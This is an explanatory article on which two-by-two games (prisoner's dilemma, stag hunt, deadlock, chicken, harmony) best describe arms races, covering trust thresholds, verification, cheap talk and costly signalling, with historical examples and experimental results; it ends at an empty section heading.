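# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or deadlock: which game describes an arms race

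## How do the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock differ?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their weapons or forces, each partly in response to the other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Many writers now describe the US–Chinese competition in advanced artificial intelligence as an arms race too. Arms races are expensive and often leave the rivals no safer than before. Scholars of international relations have relied heavily on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, to explain why states engage in them anyway.

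Most of the debate is about three games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state is tempted to arm while the other holds back. In a stag hunt, each state would rather hold back if the other does too, but fears being the only one to do so. In deadlock, a state prefers the race to a mutual limit. Any of the three can end with both sides armed, so people looking at the same race can disagree about what would stop it.

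### Two states, two choices

Two states, A and B, each decide once whether to arm or show restraint, without seeing the other's decision. This gives four possible outcomes. A state's payoff is R ("reward") when both show restraint, T ("temptation") when it alone arms, S ("sucker") when it alone shows restraint, and P ("punishment") when both arm. In the grid below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

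| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **A arms** | T, S | P, P |

The nicknames come from writing on the prisoner's dilemma and fit the other games less well. In deadlock, for example, the state prefers the "punishment", where both sides arm, to the outcome where neither does.

To fill in the grid, an analyst ranks the four outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The ranking is ordinal, so 4 means better than 2, not twice as good. The analyst needs to know which outcomes a government prefers, but not how much it values its security. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) argues that only the order matters in a game played once. That is right when a state has one choice that is always better, but too strong for the stag hunt, where how much better one outcome is than another affects how sure a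 state must be of its rival before restraint is worth the risk.

Three more terms are enough to solve the games. A state's *best response* is the choice that gives it the best outcome against a given choice by its rival. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the rival does, so a state that has one doesn't need to predict the rival's choice. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices in which neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes the pair stable, but not necessarily good for either state.

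These games leave out a great deal. Real governments choose how much to build, over years, with poor information about each other. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a teaching text for students of international politics, treats such games as metaphors rather than accurate models of real situations, which seems right.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S. Each state most prefers to be the only one armed (T), then mutual restraint (R), then mutual arming (P), and least prefers being unarmed against an armed rival (S).

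| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming. A does better by arming in either case, so arming is A's dominant strategy, and because B faces the same payoffs, it is B's too. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each gets 2. Both would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 3, but they cannot stay there because either one could move from 3 to 4 by arming.

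The argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. A government in this position would arm even if it were certain that its rival meant to hold back, because arming while the rival holds back is its favourite outcome. The rival's assurances of good intent would therefore not change the government's decision by themselves.

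The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked on military strategy, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times for pennies. At the stakes given in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993), equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They made 40 cents and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium but short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not generally play Nash equilibria. Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people are really one long game, in which each player can react to what the other did before. His objection was a good one, and it also applies to arms races,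 which go on for years between the same rivals.

The story about prisoners came a few months later. According to Roth, the mathematician Albert Tucker saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story to go with it. He used it to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, in a handout that Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both keep quiet, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Confessing corresponds to arming and silence to restraint. The handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", although Tucker often gets credit for the name "prisoner's dilemma". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first printed use of that name to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard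 Raiffa.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt swaps the top two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so the order is R > T > P > S. Each state's first choice is mutual restraint, and its second is being the only one armed.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by arming, so A should restrain. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming, so A should arm. Each side's best response is to match the other, so neither choice is dominant and the game has two equilibria. When both restrain, neither gains by arming. When both arm, neither gains by disarming alone, even though both would be better off if they disarmed together.

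The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, written in 1754. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If everyone stays in place, they all eat well. If one runs off after a passing hare, that hunter eats a little, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In 1959 Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, used the story to show why states fail to achieve what they all want under anarchy, where no higher authority can enforce their promises. Oye notes that Rousseau had used it for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that people with a pressing common interest could work together for as long as the need lasted. The game supports both readings because it has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases hares.

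In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and ranked the stag hunt's outcomes in terms of arms. The best outcome, catching the stag together, represents cooperation and disarmament. The second best, chasing a hare while the others stay at their posts, represents keeping a high level of arms while others disarm. The third, in which everyone chases hares, represents an arms competition with a high risk of war. The worst, staying at one's post while the others chase hares, represents disarming alone.

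Jervis gives several reasons why a player in the stag hunt might expect a rival to abandon its own first choice. The rival may not understand the situation, or may be unable to resist chasing a passing hare. In a larger group, the rival may be willing to cooperate but doubt that some other member will. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because a hunter who learns that others doubt the group has more reason to leave, and the doubt then becomes justified. Two states that both sincerely want disarmament can start an arms race by voicing such doubts.

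W. W. Norton's primer gives the example of two states that keep troops on their common border, each only to guard against the other. Having the troops so close together risks accidents. Neither state wants to attack, so both would be better off if both pulled back, but neither wants to be the only one to do so. Each will withdraw if it trusts the other to withdraw, and otherwise the troops will stay where they are.

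### Deadlock

In deadlock, the order is T > P > R > S. A state still most wants to be the only one armed, but it now prefers an arms race over a mutual limit on arms.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 3 by arming. Arming is dominant for A and, by the same steps, for B, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both arm, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But here no other outcome is better for both states than the equilibrium, which gives each of them 3. Mutual restraint gives each of them 2, and each of the remaining outcomes gives one state 4 and the other 1.

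Oye gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control, and argues that "cooperation" has no meaning between them. If even one state has this preference, arms control cannot benefit both. A government might prefer racing because it expects to win, or because it wants the weapons for reasons that have little to do with its rival, such as the pressure from a military-industrial complex that Jervis mentions.

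Game theorists have written far less about deadlock than about the prisoner's dilemma. Oye argues that this is because deadlock's outcome follows so directly from the payoffs that there is little left to analyse. That is reasonable mathematically, but it is also a reason to be a little wary of the literature on arms races, which may over-represent the games that scholars find interesting.

Chicken, another game that comes up often, has the order T > R > S > P. Mutual arming is therefore the worst outcome, like the crash when two drivers race head-on and neither swerves. Leaving aside randomised choices, the game has two equilibria, and in each of them one side arms and the other gives way. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will never yield.

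In the game called harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so both sides show restraint without needing an agreement. Oye's example is trade between governments that each believe open markets are best for their own country even if the other keeps its tariffs.

### One outcome, three explanations

Set side by side, the three main games turn out to be close neighbours.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Equilibria |
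|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R | T | P | S | Both restrain; both arm |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T | R | P | S | Both arm |
| Deadlock | T | P | R | S | Both arm |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, which depends on whether a state would rather be the only one with the weapons or have neither side hold them. According to Jervis, the reasons to arm in a stag hunt are defensive, while in a prisoner's dilemma there are offensive ones as well. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock differ only in the order of the middle two outcomes, which depends on whether a state prefers a mutual limit to a race.

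In all three games, T is better than P, and P is better than S. The games differ only in where R, the value of mutual restraint, fits into that order.

The central difficulty in classifying an actual arms race is that both sides arming is an equilibrium of all three games. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, the rivals have missed an outcome that both preferred, whereas in deadlock no such outcome exists. Counting warships or missiles can't distinguish the games, because it reveals what the two states chose but not how they ranked the outcome they never reached. Diplomats who mistake a deadlock for a prisoner's dilemma may spend years on a treaty that one side does not want, and those who mistake a stag hunt for a deadlock may never propose limits that both sides would have kept.

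Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". An analyst should first check whether the two sides have a common interest, and only if they do ask why it went unrealised. This is a sensible order of inquiry, but it cannot settle any particular case. That depends on how the two governments would rank mutual cooperation (R), which they may not have considered themselves.

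Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 to show that officials do rank outcomes in this way. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, the better option.

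In the notation above, that is T > P > S, the part of the ranking that all three games share. As Jervis observes, the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side would build. It does hint that the game was not deadlock, because if two railways would leave Britain where it was, minus the money, Britain should have preferred no railways. But we can't tell from what Nicholson wrote whether Britain would also have preferred no railways to having the only one, which would make the game a stag hunt on its side. We can't tell this for Russia either.

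## Which two-by-two games can produce an arms race?

The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock are three of the 78 games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer counted these games in *A Taxonomy of 2x2 Games* (1966). Two assumptions are enough to identify the very few that can describe an arms race.

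### From 78 games to six

A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so pairing each of A's rankings with each of B's gives 24 × 24 = 576 grids. Swapping a grid's two rows or its two columns doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times and the 576 grids reduce to 144 games. In 12 of those, A and B face the same problem, so swapping the players changes nothing. The other 132 form 66 mirror-image pairs, and counting each pair as one game gives 66 + 12 = 78 distinct games.

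The list is this short only because each player has two choices. Austin Williams, then a mathematics student at Portland State University, calculated that giving each player a third choice raises the number of games to nearly two billion. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) reports that most authors who model a particular conflict as a small game take their grid from Rapoport and Guyer's list.

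Suppose that each state, whether or not it arms, would rather see its rival show restraint, so R > S and T > P. This is usually a safe assumption, although a government might conceivably be glad to see a rival ruin itself by spending on weapons. Only six of the 24 rankings satisfy both conditions.

| Ranking | Game | Best response to restraint | Best response to arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > T > P > S | Stag hunt | Restrain | Arm |
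| T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Arm | Arm |
| T > P > R > S | Deadlock | Arm | Arm |
| T > R > S > P | Chicken | Arm | Restrain |
| R > T > S > P | Harmony | Restrain | Restrain |
| R > S > T > P | Harmony | Restrain | Restrain |

Pairs of these rankings make up 21 of the 78 games. For a race to last, each state must also prefer both being armed to being the only one unarmed (P > S). This is true in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, but not in chicken or either version of harmony. The three rankings that meet this condition combine into six games, of which three give both states the same ranking and three give them different ones.

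### Crises in which the two sides want different things

Two governments may rank the outcomes differently. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing emphasized this in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), a study of sixteen international crises. Zagare (2018) reports in *The Deterrence Project* that the research covered thirteen of the crises in depth and three less fully, including the one between the United States and Japan in 1940–41.

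In a crisis, each side can stand firm or give way. Snyder and Diesing worked out what each side would get from each of the four combinations, ranked those outcomes separately for each side, and put both rankings in one grid. For the crisis of July 1914, one possible outcome included Austria and Germany gaining control of Serbia.

One of their mixed games, "called bluff", sets a player with prisoner's dilemma preferences (A) against a player with chicken preferences (B). In the only equilibrium, A stands firm and B gives way, because a clash is B's worst outcome. If standing firm means arming, then arming is A's dominant strategy, but there is no race because B does not arm in response.

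### Races when each side knows the other's mind

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, say they selected a different set of games from Snyder and Diesing's because arms races last much longer than crises. They analyse one participant's ranking of the outcomes at a time and then combine the rankings into games, so "prisoner's dilemma" can describe a single state's preferences. The same usage is convenient here, so a deadlock player is a state with deadlock preferences, whoever its rival is.

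With full information, each government knows how the other ranks the outcomes and what it is building. A government with prisoner's dilemma or deadlock preferences still arms. Two such governments therefore arm continually, even without mistakes or mistrust.

An arms race between two stag hunt players is harder to explain. Mutual arming is an equilibrium for them too, but if each knows that the other also likes mutual restraint best, it is unclear why they would keep arming. O'Neill notes that game theorists who had heard of the stag hunt tended to dismiss it as trivial for this reason, until some theorists argued in the late 1980s that the good equilibrium might not be self-enforcing. Downs and colleagues treat the stag hunt as an important special case and discuss it separately.

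Downs and colleagues leave chicken out because it is highly unstable and, in their view, not a realistic model of an arms race, in which both sides continually defect. If both chicken players are arming, each would do better by stopping, even if the other kept arming. Two such states might both arm for a while, but it is hard to imagine them doing so for decades. Downs and colleagues cite a list of eight arms races that the political scientist Samuel Huntington drew up in 1958, the shortest of which lasted six years.

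Excluding chicken seems right for arms races that involve years of shipbuilding, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell introduced chicken in 1957 as an analogy for the arms race. His image of two drivers heading for a collision fits a nuclear standoff better. According to O'Neill, the game was not put in a two-by-two grid until 1965, when Rapoport did so.

### What uncertainty adds

Governments rarely have full information. Downs and colleagues examine four complications: states misrepresent their aims, have imperfect intelligence, misread what they do see, and don't fully control their own forces. Without full information, some of the games that Downs and colleagues had excluded can produce arms races.

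The stag hunt is the clearest example of how a mistaken belief can start an arms race. A state with stag hunt preferences may wrongly believe that its rival has deadlock preferences, expect it to arm, and arm too. Or it may judge the rival's preferences correctly but arm because it believes a false report that the rival has new missiles. In either case, if the rival also has stag hunt preferences, it sees real weapons and arms in response. The two states are then in a race even though neither's preferences have changed.

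Chicken can also produce an arms race if each side believes that the other is about to give way. Both keep building because they expect to win soon, and the race lasts as long as both remain overconfident. Harmony is less likely to produce one, because a state that prefers restraint whatever its rival does has no reason to care what the rival is planning. Such a state can enter a race only if its government does not fully control its arms programme, for example if the navy orders ships that the government does not want.

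Uncertainty about a rival matters more to some states than to others. In Baliga and Sjöström's model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each government knows its own type but not its rival's. A "normal" type arms only if it is almost sure that the rival will. A "fairly tough" type prefers to do whatever it thinks the rival is most likely to do, and a "very tough" type is more inclined to arm than either. The fairly tough type, which most resembles a stag hunt player, has the most to gain from finding out what the rival will do. The other two mainly want the rival not to arm.

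### A deadlock player against a stag hunt player

Suppose A is a deadlock player, B is a stag hunt player, and both know this. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

A has the same payoffs as in ordinary deadlock, so it arms whatever B does. B has no dominant strategy, but it can work out that A will arm. Against an armed A, B gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming, so it arms too. The other three cells are unstable because A would leave either cell in the top row and B would leave the bottom left.

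B prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including arming while A holds back. It races only because of A's preferences, though it may build as many ships as A does. Reassurance from B would not help, since A isn't arming out of fear. Trusting A more would not help B either, because B is right to expect A to arm.

A would not want a limit on arms either, because moving from the bottom right cell to the top left would raise B's payoff from 2 to 4 but lower A's from 3 to 2. If A were a prisoner's dilemma player, mutual arming would still be the only equilibrium, but the same move would raise A's payoff from 2 to 3. Both states would then have a reason to negotiate a limit, provided they could enforce it.

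The table below gives the outcome for every pairing of the three rankings under full information.

| | B: stag hunt | B: prisoner's dilemma | B: deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: stag hunt** | Both restrain or both arm; a limit helps both | Both arm; a limit would help both | Both arm; a limit would help only A |
| **A: prisoner's dilemma** | Both arm; a limit would help both | Both arm; a limit would help both | Both arm; a limit would help only A |
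| **A: deadlock** | Both arm; a limit would help only B | Both arm; a limit would help only B | Both arm; a limit would help neither |

Without enforcement, mutual restraint is stable only when both states have stag hunt preferences. If either state has prisoner's dilemma or deadlock preferences, an arms race is certain.

### Objections to the grid

Governments choose how many weapons to build, but a two-by-two game lets them choose only between arming and restraint, so it can't answer some important questions about quantity. Downs and colleagues raise one themselves. Suppose that B builds defences that make each of A's weapons 10% less effective. A might buy fewer weapons because each achieves less for the money, or more because it needs more to do the same job. By their rough arithmetic, A builds more weapons if a 10% rise in the price of military effect cuts its demand for that effect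 by 5%, and fewer if the rise cuts demand by 15%.

Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that even a repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out the facts that weapons accumulate and that states can use them. In his simplest model, two identical states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is valuable enough relative to the cost of building, and the states are patient enough, both build until neither could win by secretly building one more unit. When each has *a* units, this requires *a* + 1 < *ma*, so they stop at the first whole number above 1/(*m* − 1).

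If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, each state builds one unit and stops. If it needs twice as many, each builds two, and if it needs one and a half times as many, each builds three. As this ratio, *m*, approaches 1, the number of units each state builds before stopping grows without limit, and at 1 the race is permanent. "Both arm" in a two-by-two grid covers all of these cases, from a brief build-up that ends without a treaty to a race that never ends.

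Fearon also studies a "greedy" state that values conquest facing a "security seeker" that does not. The greedy state has no reason to build a large army it will never be able to use. So if the security seeker arms and the greedy state does not, the race ends peacefully, and on average the security seeker arms more. An ambitious state is therefore not necessarily a deadlock player. The deadlock ranking fits a state that wants its weapons even after its rival has matched them, which is a stronger assumption than valuing conquest.

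A state's order of preferences may also change during the race. In Fearon's later model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), paying for deterrence makes the status quo less attractive to a state, so its rival has more to fear and more reason to arm in turn. The usual two-by-two game leaves out this change because its payoffs are fixed at the start.

Another objection is that states are not single actors. The political scientist James Rosenau complained in 1971 that leaders in game models never need to placate anyone at home. O'Neill replies that the modeller decides who the players are, and cites a model of the Cold War with six: the government, the electorate and the military-industrial complex on each side. The two military-industrial complexes could not openly collude, but they knew how to advance their common goals. This is a good defence of game theory in general,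 but it is less helpful for two-by-two games, which have only two players.

The most serious practical objection is that the analyst chooses the ranking of outcomes. O'Neill describes how Frank Zagare derived from a set of axioms that mutual deterrence is a prisoner's dilemma, while Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour criticised the axioms and concluded that it is chicken. Some researchers have asked people instead. The psychologist Scott Plous sent questionnaires to every member of the US Senate and to the Soviet Politburo, among others, asking about the benefits if each superpower cut its nuclear arsenal. Thirty-two senators returned data, and the Politburo did not respond. Another researcher, studying the Cyprus crisis, interviewed Greek students but could not reach Turkish ones.

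### Wagner's criticism and the replies

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars use them to explain. He wanted models of how states enforce agreements under anarchy. Downs and colleagues report that he also argued that each player should be able to respond to the other's move. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, cite him for a similar point about crises, in which moves and countermoves decide the result.

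If A moves first in the stag hunt and B sees what A has done, the bad equilibrium disappears. If A restrains, B prefers to restrain too, and A gets its best outcome. If A arms, B arms, and A gets its third best. A therefore restrains. The same change makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because B arms whatever it sees. So if states can observe each other and respond before any harm is done, much of the fear in the stag hunt has no basis.

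Downs and colleagues reply that Wagner is defining the problem away. They argue that if a state can respond to its rival within a week, the analyst should model the rivalry as one game a week. This is a fair way to keep the two-by-two grid, because building takes time and each side must still commit itself for a while without knowing what the other is doing. But they thereby concede that a single round is not the whole game, and the best choice in one round may not be the best over a long series.

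A more general defence is to use the grid as Oye does, "in a purely instrumental fashion", and to treat each ranking as a hypothesis about a government. The three rankings predict the same arms totals but different responses to a proposed limit with reliable inspection. A deadlock government should refuse the limit. A prisoner's dilemma government should accept it, then cheat wherever the inspectors cannot see. A stag hunt government should keep to the limit even there, as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

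These are real tests, but they are easy to rig. O'Neill observes that someone who models a past event can't take credit for predicting it, because the outcome is already known. If an analyst calls a rivalry deadlock because the talks failed, deadlock can't then explain why they failed. Each side's ranking of the outcomes has to come from other evidence, such as what ministers told one another in private before the talks.

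## What does restraint require: trust or verification?

A state with stag hunt preferences shows restraint only if it is sure enough that its rival will do the same. How sure it must be depends on the sizes of the four payoffs as well as their order.

### The trust threshold

Suppose A believes that B will show restraint with probability *p*. If A restrains, it gets *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average. If A arms, it gets *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Restraint is at least as good as arming when

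*p*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(P − S).

The left side is what A gains by restraining alongside a rival that restrains, and the right side is what A loses by restraining against a rival that arms, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

| R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/8 |
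| 4 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 12/13 |

All three rows are stag hunts with the same order of preferences, but they call for very different behaviour. In the second row, mutual restraint is so valuable that A should risk it even if there is a 7 in 8 chance that B will arm. In the third, being the only one unarmed is so disastrous that A should arm if it thinks the chance that B will arm is more than 1 in 13.

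The threshold concerns what B will do, not what B wants. Suppose A is 90% sure that B is a stag hunt player. A also thinks that such a player would hold back only half the time, because it has its own doubts about A, and that any other kind would always arm. Then *p* is 45%, and A should arm even in the first row.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no value of *p*, the probability A assigns to B's restraint, is high enough to make restraint A's better choice. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, restraint earns A 1 + 2*p* on average and arming earns 2 + 2*p*, which is always 1 more.

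A penalty can change this. Suppose B would detect A's arming with probability *q* and could then impose a penalty worth F. Arming against a rival that restrains now earns T − *q*F on average, so A does at least as well by restraining if *q*F ≥ T − R. Since T − R is 1, a penalty of 2 is enough if the chance of detection is at least 1 in 2, and a penalty of 10 is enough if it is at least 1 in 10. No court can fine a great power, so the penalty usually has to come from the rival, which can take up arms again in later rounds. Meeting the condition gives A a reason to restrain only if it expects B to restrain too. If A expects B to cheat, it still risks ending up with S by restraining.

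Inspection therefore helps in different ways in the two games. In a stag hunt, A can use it to learn whether B is holding back, which can lift *p* above the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that B is holding back gives A no reason to do the same. Inspection helps there by raising *q*, but only if someone will act on what the inspectors find. In deadlock, inspectors would be checking compliance with a limit that at least one side does not want.

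The rule this suggests, trust for the stag hunt and verification for the prisoner's dilemma, is too simple, because the stakes matter at least as much as the type of game. In the third row of the table, a state can tolerate only a 1 in 13 risk, so it will want close inspection before it disarms, however friendly its rival seems. Inspection can also give it time to respond to cheating, which makes S less bad. If early warning raises S from −10 to 0, the threshold falls from 12/13 to 2/3. A prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation and a heavy penalty, on the other hand, may need only an occasional check.

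### How a small doubt spreads

Two states that both want restraint may still fail to reach the threshold. Baliga and Sjöström show how this can happen even when each is nearly sure the other is not aggressive. In their model, mutual restraint is worth 0. Arming costs a state *c*, and each government knows only its own *c*. Arming also brings a gain of μ if the rival is unarmed. An unarmed state facing an armed rival loses *d*, which is larger than any possible *c*.

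In the notation used here, R = 0, T = μ − *c*, P = −*c* and S = −*d*. A government whose cost of arming, *c*, is below μ arms whatever its rival does. One whose cost is above μ is a stag hunt player, with a trust threshold of (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − μ). This threshold rises as *c* falls, so a stag hunt player that minds the cost of arming less needs more trust to show restraint.

Suppose that *d* is 10, μ is 0.4, and a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 5% of possible governments would arm whatever the rival did. But a government with a cost slightly above 0.4 will not accept a 5% risk of facing an armed rival, so it arms too. Including all such governments, the share that arms is 11%. That risk leads governments with higher costs to arm, and the share rises to 18%, then 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and 100%. Both states arm, although there is a 90% chance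 that both would have preferred mutual restraint.

The chain reaches governments at every cost level if the distribution of costs satisfies what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition: F(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where F(*c*) is the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the fear can stop spreading, because a government with a higher cost does not expect to meet one of them. The condition also fails if each side has a fairly precise idea of the other's costs. There is no chain if one side's preferences are common knowledge.

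So the doubt about whether a rival is aggressive can be tiny, but the doubt about how much it minds arming has to be large. Doubt that large seems plausible between two secretive governments that have only just become rivals, but less plausible between two that have studied each other's budgets and politics for decades.

People can also end up in the bad equilibrium when nobody doubts anyone else's preferences. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but paid a charge that rose with their own number. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. Anyone who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Over ten rounds, the lowest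 number fell to 1 in every group, and most people ended up choosing it.

Nobody in these groups had to fear a hostile player. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the subjects were uncertain only about what the others would choose.

The size of the groups explains a good deal. Someone deciding between 7 and 1 needs at least an even chance that nobody else will choose 1. With one partner, that means being 50% sure of that partner. With 14 others who choose independently, it means being about 95% sure of each. When Van Huyck and colleagues had fixed pairs play the game, most pairs reached 7, and some later experimenters have concluded that coordination failure is the exception. The result for pairs is encouraging for a race between two states, but the pairs risked only cents and could try again a minute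 later.

### Promises

Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, doubted that the simplest remedy, a promise of restraint from both sides, would help. In the first row of the table above, a state that intends to arm gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival arms. It therefore wants its rival to believe it will hold back, just as an honest state does. Both kinds of state would make the promise, so the rival can't use it to tell them apart. In Aumann's words, quoted by Charness (2000) in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

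Baliga and Sjöström accept the difficulty but find a way around it, using the three types of government described earlier: normal, fairly tough and very tough. Before deciding whether to arm, each government sends either a dovish or a hawkish message. Normal and very tough governments send the dovish one, and fairly tough governments send the hawkish one. A scheme in which all tough governments announced that they were tough and the others promised peace would fail, because the toughest would lie.

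If both messages are dovish, normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm. If both are hawkish, neither side arms, because each has revealed that it is not very tough. If one is dovish and the other hawkish, both arm.

Each type has a reason to behave this way. A very tough government poses as a dove so that it can arm while its rival does not. A fairly tough one accepts a greater chance of a race in exchange for knowing what its rival will do. A normal one risks trusting a rival that claims to be a dove because very tough governments are rare and the fairly tough ones, through which fear would otherwise have spread, have identified themselves. If μ is small enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

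This is a clever proof that talk can work, but it is hard to picture two governments disarming because each has threatened the other. The model also has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk cannot help.

In experiments, promises have worked a little better than Aumann's argument implies. Charness found that messages helped people reach the efficient outcome, especially when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action. In other experiments, agreements were less likely to hold in games like Aumann's, where each player wants the other to take a particular action whatever it plans to do itself.

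### Costly signals

A state can also try to prove its intentions by doing something a hostile state would not, such as cutting its forces or buying weapons that are useful mainly for defence. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this kind of reassurance, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains and tests his model.

The game has two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be smaller than in the second. "Benign" players have stag hunt preferences and "hostile" players have prisoner's dilemma preferences. In the second round of Yoder and Haynes's version, a benign player earns $1 from mutual restraint, 67 cents from arming alone, 33 cents if both arm and nothing if it alone restrains. A hostile player earns 67 cents from mutual restraint and $1 from arming alone, and its other payoffs are the same. Both types therefore earn nothing if a rival exploits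 their restraint, but only the hostile type earns more by exploiting a rival's restraint than by matching it.

Suppose each player has a one in three chance of being benign, and benign players continue to show restraint only towards a partner that restrained in the first round. If the first-round stakes are 80% of the second-round stakes, the expected earnings over both rounds work out as follows:

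| | Restrains in round one | Arms in round one |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player** | 82 cents | 69 cents |
| **Hostile player** | 73 cents | 78 cents |

When benign players restrain and hostile ones arm, the first move reveals which is which. But if the first-round stakes are only 20%, a hostile player expects 60 cents from pretending to be benign and 44 cents from arming at once. It therefore pretends, and restraint becomes weak evidence that a player is benign. If the first-round stakes are too high, even benign players won't risk restraint. Kydd concluded that there is always a suitable first step between two benign states, however little they trust each other, though it must be smaller when they trust each other less.

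His main historical example was Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Gorbachev's unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s persuaded even wary observers that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, over 18 sessions. They varied the chance that a player was benign (a third, a half or two thirds) and the first-round stakes (from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice those stakes). Players knew their own type and these odds, but not their partner's type.

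The signal worked roughly as Kydd had described. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often, and initial distrust mattered more, than the model predicted. When each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at intermediate stakes, where the model predicts reassurance is possible.

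Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to how governments behave. But the experiment's conditions were unusually favorable to reassurance, because everyone knew the odds and the payoffs and saw exactly what their partner had done. Governments rarely have any of these advantages, though they do have more than two rounds in which to reassure each other.

### The price of inspection

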